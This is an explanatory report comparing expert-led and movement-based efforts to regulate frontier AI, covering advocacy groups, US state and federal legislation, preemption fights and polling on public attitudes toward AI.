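# Technocratic and movement-based responses to AI: can a political force be built to govern AI rather than halt it?

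## What is the difference between a technocratic and a movement response to AI?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Governments have to decide what those companies may build and what they owe everyone else. People who want firm public rules disagree about how to get them. Some favour a technocratic approach, in which experts with access to officials and companies try to shape policy without organising the public. Others want to build a movement, in which many people and groups act together over time to press shared demands on those in power.

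For most of its history, AI safety advocacy was largely the work of experts. They took safety research jobs inside AI companies, went into government or lobbied from think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". This approach depends on persuasion, because advisers usually have no way to punish officials at the next election for ignoring good advice.

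Movement organisers try to supply that missing pressure by creating a constituency, a group whose votes, money or labour a politician expects to gain or lose over an issue. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* sets out the likely steps, though he opposes taking them. Organisers find people who already have doubts about AI and introduce them to the safety arguments. They bring these people together locally and online, recruit more with material for a general audience, and then point legislators to this constituency when a bill comes up. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that in October 2026 Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

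A movement is more than public opinion as measured by polls. Answering a poll takes almost no effort, and a large majority may hold a view that never affects how anyone votes. Political analysts therefore distinguish the side people take on an issue from its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. An interest group lobbies for the stake its members or funders have in a policy, and it can do that with a dozen staff and no followers. A party runs candidates and tries to hold office itself. In practice, these categories overlap. Guardrails Alliance presents itself as a coalition of workers and organisers, but Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described its launch as that of a $5 million super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A super PAC can be part of a movement,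 but it isn't one by itself because it needs only donors.

### Who acts, and what they want

Whether to build a movement and whether to stop AI are separate questions, though arguments about the first tend to turn into arguments about the second. Governing AI means setting binding public rules on how companies build, use and profit from the technology while development continues. Halting AI means stopping frontier development or its infrastructure, temporarily or permanently. Both experts and movements can ask for either. Below is one group for each combination, classified by its stated demands.

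| | Governing AI | Halting AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts with access** | American Innovation Policy Forum: a centre-left policy vision for AI | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): a coordinated international response to halt AI development or regulate it strictly |
| **Organised public** | Guardrails Alliance: rules and accountability for AI | PauseAI: a pause in frontier development |

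None of the four fits its cell perfectly. The American Innovation Policy Forum, run by alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations, wants to shape the Democratic position on AI ahead of 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). It plans listening sessions across the country. This is consultation rather than organising, because attendees hand their concerns to former officials, who take them to Washington. The group's announced aim doesn't call for halting AI, so it belongs, a little loosely, under governing.

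MIRI is a research institute in Berkeley whose founders did much to shape the idea of existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analysed MIRI's 2025 statement of the problem and found a proposal to "either halt or strictly regulate" development through international coordination. If MIRI proposed only strict regulation, it would belong with those who want to govern AI rather than halt it. Its leading figures have also turned to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March 2026.

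Guardrails Alliance presents itself as a group that wants to govern AI rather than halt it. Its members are "not anti-technology", according to its *Who we are*, and believe AI can be good for people if it comes with rules and accountability. Shaunna Thomas, who speaks for the group, went further in *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*, an interview with Holzman after the 2026 midterm elections. She said she wanted democratic governance over the technology before its deployment, and that the public sees slowing data centres as a way of slowing AI generally. Anyone with the power to delay each deployment could slow the technology considerably without ever asking for a halt.

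PauseAI is the easiest group to classify. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!' A nascent AI protest coalition* recounts that it was founded in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier development. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer that people may join for any reason as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions. This means people with very different concerns can join in support of a single demand.

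A conditional pause falls between governing AI and halting it. It is a commitment to stop or slow development if a stated condition is met, such as rivals doing the same. Stop the AI Race, the San Francisco protest where Soares spoke, demanded that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does too. A company that made this promise could keep training new models until its competitors had signed up. Until then the promise would work like a rule on a continuing industry, and afterwards it would work like a halt. Much would depend on who checks whether the condition has been met, and a company that expects its rivals to refuse risks very little by promising.

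Some organisations also fit more than one row. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, published an open letter in 2023 asking AI laboratories to stop training state-of-the-art systems for at least six months. In March 2026 it helped coordinate a joint declaration of 34 principles. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists the American Federation of Teachers, faith organisations and the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories. The specific measures it mentions, such as labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, would govern AI rather than halt it. The same month, the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states to take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley".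 The campaign adds public outreach to the think tank's policy work, though people who watch an advertisement have not yet joined a movement.

One British group, Pull the Plug, does not fit anywhere in the table. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion started it in late 2025. It calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who would decide how AI should be developed. Despite the group's name, its demand is about who decides, and an assembly could set rules for AI development or stop it.

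### Why the field preferred experts

Few people worried about existential risk, and those who did saw it as a technical problem. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field built on the idea that a small group of very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world without anyone's permission. On that view, explaining the problem to voters would achieve little, because voters were not drafting policy.

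Early advocates also feared that public or political interest might start the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that they hoped to prevent. This fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership and became part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

Effective altruism strengthened the habit. Its adherents use quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. They channelled talent and money into early safety research, so the field shared donors, conferences and manners with a community that prized long written arguments and private meetings. Oldenburg and Papyshev list Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark among the thinkers who favoured expert-led governance over wider democratic deliberation. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, is now buying advertisements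 in Iowa and Kentucky.

Some insiders had doubts before the politics changed. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI and asked them what mistakes the field had made. Eight thought it too insular, though mostly they weren't calling for mass politics. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that two complained that safety researchers had brushed aside AI ethicists, who work on present harms such as racism and sexism. Others wanted more contact with universities or the social sciences, or less jargon.

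Only three respondents said that the field had underestimated winning over the public and passing policy as a route to safety. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to mistrust of governments and too little faith that societies can solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Three respondents called advocating a pause a mistake and one favoured pausing, so doubts about the field's insularity did not imply support for a halt.

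Daniel Filan compared AI safety with environmentalism, which mostly puts pressure on oil companies from outside, while AI safety people went to work for the companies they feared. He found it hard to say which approach was better. McLean did not claim that his interviewees were representative. He chose people partly because he could reach them, nobody from MIRI took part, and respondents who did not raise a complaint had not necessarily rejected it. The interviews show that some people in the field had these regrets by early 2024, but they provide little evidence of how common the regrets were.

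### Why the choice became pressing

Some of the experts' gains proved easy to undo. President Trump, for instance, rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. Meanwhile, the industry began to organise for elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC network that Fortune (2025) put at $100 million. The advisers had relied on being right, and they now faced opponents who could help unseat legislators.

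The industry's allies were also pressing for preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a provision against state AI rules to a budget package but failed amid resistance from both parties. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states whose AI rules it considered excessive, according to Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026).

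The public then got involved, largely without an invitation from AI safety organisations. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an essay on her site jasmi.news, the writer Jasmine Sun defined AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists see AI as something that out-of-touch billionaires make and push onto people who never asked for it. Whether they find ChatGPT useful hardly matters. The definition concerns who holds power over AI, so a populist may want strict rules, a share of the profits or no data centres at all. Sun also noticed that officials reacted quickly. In February 2026 people in Washington were telling her that policymakers were too paralysed to act, but by late March the same circles were scrambling for an AI agenda.

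State politicians also acted. Brookings (2026) reported that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had generally supported data centres, put restrictions on them after his Republican opponent called him too favourable to technology firms. This gave safety advocates an opportunity, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that their new allies "don't necessarily share" the most extreme fears. The coalition may disagree about what to ask for even if it agrees about its opponent.

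### The main positions

Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues against building a safety movement. He expects movement capture, in which other aims displace the ones the movement was founded for. He also thinks a radical flank, the part with more extreme demands or tactics than the moderates, would damage the experts' credibility. He would rather see narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright.

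Humans First set out to build a movement across party lines. Alex McCoy, the founding head of its left coalition, told Transformer that the safety cause will never match the industry's power unless it allies with other constituencies. The cross-party effort ended in spring 2026, when the group turned to conservative activists alone and its progressive staff left to start their own organisation, according to the newsletter The Dossier. The Dossier also accuses Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting activity that a sponsor paid for or arranged as spontaneous public support. McCoy helped to found the new organisation, Irreplaceable.

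Guardrails Alliance wants a broad coalition of union members, parents, safety researchers and progressives to push for rules for AI. PauseAI also wants a movement, but to push for a pause in AI development.

Leading the Future argues for a single national framework with lighter regulation, which it says would support American jobs and help the country win the race with China. Like Guardrails Alliance, it says it wants rules that let development continue, but the two disagree over how strict those rules should be and whether states may add their own. Marc Andreessen, one of the super PAC's funders, argues more generally that growth is the source of nearly everything good and technology is the only unlimited source of growth, so a rule that slows builders down makes everyone worse off. Not all AI companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly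 candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a rival super PAC for candidates who favour stricter oversight.

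## What has expert-led AI policy won, and how much of it has lasted?

Experts had been winning AI policies without voter support for about two years when AI investors began funding election campaigns. The table lists the main results since 2023 and where each stood in early December 2026. Credit is hard to assign exactly because legislators act for several reasons, and much of the public was already worried about AI when the later results came.

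| Date | Result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) | Still testing frontier models, without a frontier AI law behind it |
| 2023 onwards | Company safety policies | Still in place, but Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 |
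| 2024 | EU AI Act | In force, with duties on high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Dead: the governor vetoed it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, final text | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| By October 2026 | Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
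| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

### Orders and promises

Biden's order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also assigned work to federal agencies. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), by July 2024 the new US AI Safety Institute had drawn up guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published final frameworks on the risks of generative AI.

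Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and no group of voters was likely to punish him for it. Critics of the technocratic approach see this as its weakness. They argue that influence based on access to officials lasts only as long as those officials stay in office, and that an opponent who replaces them can undo its results without losing political support.

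Some of the work survived. The safety institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order's reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and state legislators later used the same threshold in their own laws.

The British institute has done better. Transformer credits it with recruiting leading technical staff from the AI companies to evaluate models, and with inspiring similar institutes in other countries. It survived a change of governing party in 2024, and in September 2026 it reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). But the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of the same month lists no frontier AI bill, so companies still give the institute access voluntarily.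 The institute has probably lasted partly because it gives ministers useful information and places little burden on the companies.

Experts inside the companies won safety policies, which set out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Transformer also credits them with securing significant computing power for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Critics worry about "safetywashing", where a company uses this work to look responsible while building ever more powerful models as fast as it can.

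In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because Anthropic had made the pledge itself, it could withdraw it without any intervention by a hostile official.

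The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also a promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. Safety advocates had wanted outside audits since at least SB 1047, so they could claim credit for much of the content. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

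On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that the companies will hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies made a weaker commitment on board oversight, saying only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date. Missing these deadlines would embarrass a company, but it would not be fined.

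The voluntary form also creates antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between companies to "pace" AI development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings to set common standards may raise the same concern. A voluntary agreement can't exempt its signatories from antitrust law, though Congress could do so by statute.

### Why some laws survived

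Expert-drafted laws have a better record, though they started badly. SB 1047 was a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, with AI safety advocates among its sponsors. It covered only very large and expensive models, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, follow a published safety plan, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them nothing, because the industry would resist any worthwhile rule.

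That conclusion now looks too strong. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that drew on their report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 mainly requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It left out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and general duty of care.

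Other states then went further, and much of what Newsom vetoed has since returned in separate measures. New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The act requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a public safety authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks and send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Illinois' SB 315 brings back independent audits, and new California laws from October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

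These laws are modest. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The laws also regulate disclosure more than conduct. SB 53 requires a company to have a safety framework but largely lets the company decide how strict to make it, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge less than two months after it took effect.

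Still, nobody can cancel these statutes with a signature; they stay until a legislature changes them or a court strikes them down. New York is also adding people whose jobs depend on its statute, the RAISE Act. The state has created an office to run the act and opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

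In Europe, opponents of the AI Act got a delay rather than a repeal. According to Transformer, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the Act's requirements on transparency and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Legislators relaxed technical duties that few voters follow and added prohibitions that almost any voter would understand, roughly as critics of technocracy would predict.

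A statute can also fail under pressure, as Colorado's AI Act of 2024 did. The act covered many ordinary businesses that used AI for important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

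The contrast with New York suggests that an expert-drafted law lasts longer if it burdens a few very rich companies and leaves local businesses alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

### The fight over preemption

If Congress overrides all state AI laws, companies that dislike them don't need to defeat them one by one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and more than 90% of it is extra tax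 revenue from faster AI adoption.

The group's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small firms, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair worry about state technology law in general, but a weaker objection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply to companies training the largest models.

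The first big attempt to block state AI laws was a budget provision that Senator Cruz championed. The House passed it in May 2025 as a ten-year moratorium. Supporters didn't need Democratic votes in the Senate, because a budget package needs only a simple majority there, but they lost Republican votes.

Several people and groups helped defeat the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his programme, *War Room*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and on artists' rights over their voice and likeness. She abandoned the deal about a day later and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for removal.

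The 99 votes to remove the provision overstate the Senate's support for state AI laws, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

Leicht gives most of the credit to public opinion. He argues that Bannon and Blackburn drew on existing popular support for AI regulation, and that senators gave way because they believed the opposition was genuine. He says PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Leicht has a stake in this reading, since he argues that organised support would have looked less authentic. He also leaves out some plainer motives. State officials wanted to keep their own powers, and Blackburn's state had a music industry and a law to protect performers from AI imitations.

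Experts benefited from the vote against the ten-year moratorium more than they helped win it. In July 2025 SB 53 and the RAISE Act had not yet become law, and the moratorium would have killed them or made them unenforceable. Specialists had worked out what the bills should contain, but a populist broadcaster, a Tennessee senator and a large group of state officials kept it possible to pass them. As far as the record shows, the two groups had no joint plan.

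Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In late 2025 House Republican leaders sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, but gave up when they met opposition in both parties. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed the executive order that created the Justice Department's task force. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

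The White House then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission can't preempt state law either.

Meanwhile two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, were trying to trade preemption for federal safety rules. Their draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also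 objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

On 23 July the pair introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the June draft according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. In return, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

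After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan changed the terms of the bargain. Her 19 November outline proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

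Eighteen months of effort have not produced a preemption statute. Supporters of preemption have done best through lawsuits, funding conditions and letters from the White House, none of which required a vote. Public anger helped stop legislators who would have had to defend a vote to their constituents, but it had much less effect on a Justice Department task force.

A federal safety law may be no closer. At the Washington panel where Schruers spoke on 1 December, neither Butler nor the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia expected Congress to pass one within a year. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also thinks federal debate may stall and that states could do more as a result, which it considers bad for innovation.

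### The case for leaving it to experts

Defenders of the technocratic approach can accept most of this record and still argue that a movement would have done worse. Leicht's main reason is that nobody yet knows which AI safety policies will be useful. He thinks that if a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, its demand would be unworkable today. Experts can drop such a demand more quickly than a movement can, because the movement's members may treat the change as a betrayal.

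He compares this with road safety. Campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths and see what still needed fixing. AI safety has no such count, so no supporter would notice if the risk of extinction fell by half next year.

The argument is good, but it applies better to proposals than to laws. Legislators have written the 2023 threshold of 10²⁶ operations into several state laws, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computation, experts will have to ask each legislature for an amendment.

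Experts also have an advantage in negotiating detail. A mass movement can scare a senator into opposing a moratorium, but its members are unlikely to notice a badly drafted exemption. Much of the preemption fight is now over a few words in the FRONTIER Act. Somebody has to decide when a state law counts as "more protective" than the federal one, and courts that read "developer" broadly could strike down state rules that the bill was meant to leave in place.

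Some evidence supports the defenders' remaining claim, that quiet work keeps AI out of party conflict. In November 2026, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democratic chairs and one Republican chair, and more than two dozen members have joined.

Utah is a less encouraging case. Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, wrote a bill much like SB 53, with public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a House committee with no votes against. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia had kept the subject out of party conflict about as well as anyone could,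 but the bill had no constituency that Utah's senators feared more than the White House. In June he beat a sitting senator from his own party with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

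## Does public concern about AI amount to a political constituency?

Fiefia's bill died in the Utah Senate even though most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI companies. Pollsters measure which side people take, how strongly they feel, and how much priority they give the issue, and those who quote the results often confuse the three. Americans clearly lean towards caution about AI, but very few rank it as their top issue.

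### Which side people take

In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 57% said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the benefits outweigh the risks. On a similar question, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that a much lower share, 39% of adults, believed AI does more harm than good.

Much of the gap between the Gallup and NBC results probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. 52% chose that answer, and only 9% said it does more good. NBC recorded "a little of both" only when someone volunteered it, and 2% did. If the two samples were otherwise alike, leaving out the middle option added 18 points to the pessimists and 25 to the optimists. So the people in the middle are not mostly unstated opponents. Many of them probably use the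 technology, since 56% of the voters NBC polled had tried ChatGPT or something like it in the past two or three months.

NBC also asked voters how they felt about AI. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, reported that 46% had negative feelings and 26% had positive ones. More than a quarter of voters were again in neither group.

Public opinion of AI worsened in 2026, but it hasn't declined steadily over the longer term. The share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults (Gallup, 2025), then rose almost to its 2023 level in 2026. Younger adults' views have changed most. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

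Later polls found similar concern. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. In the NBC election exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than it helps, NDTV Profit (2026) reported.

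Safety advocates sometimes say that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which seems to contradict all this. They credit the figure to the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI and has surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. The drop would be meaningful only if both surveys used the same question with the same kind of sample in the same countries. The figure circulates without those details, so it does not yet establish a trend. Changing the question from "does this worry you?" to "which of these worry you most?" could produce most of such a drop without anyone changing their mind. Seismic also reportedly found that 70% want humans to stay in control of decisions, which would be surprising if the public had stopped caring about control.

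The fall could still be real. People may have become less worried about runaway machines and more worried about jobs, which would raise Gallup's overall measure while lowering Seismic's. Gallup found that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

Neither party has yet won these people over. When NBC asked which party would deal better with AI, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, 24% thought them about the same, and 33% thought neither would do a good job. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of 3,554 adults surveyed agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Democrats led by 51% to 46% in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters (*Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026), but those figures leave almost no room for voters who trusted neither. A politician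 could win votes on AI without having to overcome settled party loyalties. But voters who can't tell the parties apart on AI don't know whom to reward.

### Rules or a halt

A movement to govern AI can draw on broad support for regulation, both in general and for particular measures. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025, while only 13% thought it was doing enough. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that surveyed voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly supported a new federal AI agency and a government-designed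 safety test.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll allows a rough comparison with support for stopping, because it covered both subjects in one sample. In that poll, 73% of respondents thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, while 55% thought slowing down AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

"Slowing down" is vague enough to appeal both to someone who wants a permanent ban and to someone who wants a few extra months for safety tests. The idea was also unusually respectable that September, since major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and 69% of respondents had followed the news. Anyone who wants a halt would presumably also welcome a slowdown, so the 55% support for a slowdown is best read as an upper limit on support for a halt.

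Even against that ceiling, the governing side has potential supporters of its own. If 73% think companies have done too little and 55% favour slowing down, at least 18% of adults must hold the first view without the second. A pause campaign would struggle to recruit them, though they may not firmly support either side, because about a third of the sample took no position on slowing down. At least 28% must hold both views, and the real overlap is probably much larger. A governing movement can therefore recruit from most of the pause movement's public as well as beyond it, but many of its members would be glad to go further than its leaders.

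Data centres are the issue on which majority opinion comes closest to supporting a halt. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported that 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll would oppose a new one in their community. Yet people can oppose a data centre nearby without wanting to stop AI, or even to stop data centres elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports its researchers' August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which found 65% opposed to local construction, including 52% of Republicans. When respondents gave reasons in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

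Judging by those answers, better siting and a fair electricity tariff might satisfy many opponents. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit poll findings that voters who think AI does more harm than good also oppose data centres near them, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. The two findings are compatible. Someone who dislikes AI may still give a pollster the water supply as their reason because it is the more concrete complaint.

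### How strongly people feel

Support for a rule can be strong enough that someone would campaign for it, or so weak that they would soon forget it. Surveys usually measure this difference by offering "strongly" and "somewhat" as separate answers. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters whether the government should require independent audits of advanced AI companies. Half strongly supported the idea, another 35% somewhat supported it, and 7% opposed it.

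This result is striking for a party whose president was then trying to block state AI laws, but ARI made it easy to agree. ARI described the audits as a way to check that systems were secure and did not pose "major national security risks", and mentioned no cost. Just before that, it had asked respondents to choose between a safety review like the one for new medicines and government approval before any public release. Anyone who wanted less regulation than either option had to answer "neither", and 9% did. A fairer test would be to tell people what the audits might cost or delay and see how many still strongly supported them.

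The Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask people to weigh safety against a competing aim. Asked whether it mattered more for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. This suggests that most people want regulation despite the usual argument against it, the race with China. The poll doesn't show what they would do to get it.

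### How much AI weighs against other issues

The most encouraging figure for anyone hoping to build a constituency comes from the 2026 exit polls. In NBC's, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Four months earlier, Puck (2026), a news company, asked voters to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" and the second biggest from a list, and hardly anyone chose AI. In December 2025, Navigator Research (2026), a progressive polling project, let 1,000 registered voters choose up to five issues, and the result fell between the other two.

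| What voters had to do | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the biggest issue | Puck, July 2026 | 2% for AI |
| Choose the two biggest issues | Puck, July 2026 | 4% for AI |
| Choose up to five issues | Navigator Research, December 2025 | About 7% for AI |
| Rate data centres as a factor in their vote | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

The form of the question matters far more than any shift in opinion between July and November, or the difference between data centres and AI as subjects. Almost everyone who must choose a single issue has something more pressing than AI. In Puck's survey, 29% chose the cost of living and 17% political corruption. When voters rate issues one at a time, they can call all of them important, including any they might not have thought of before the pollster mentioned them.

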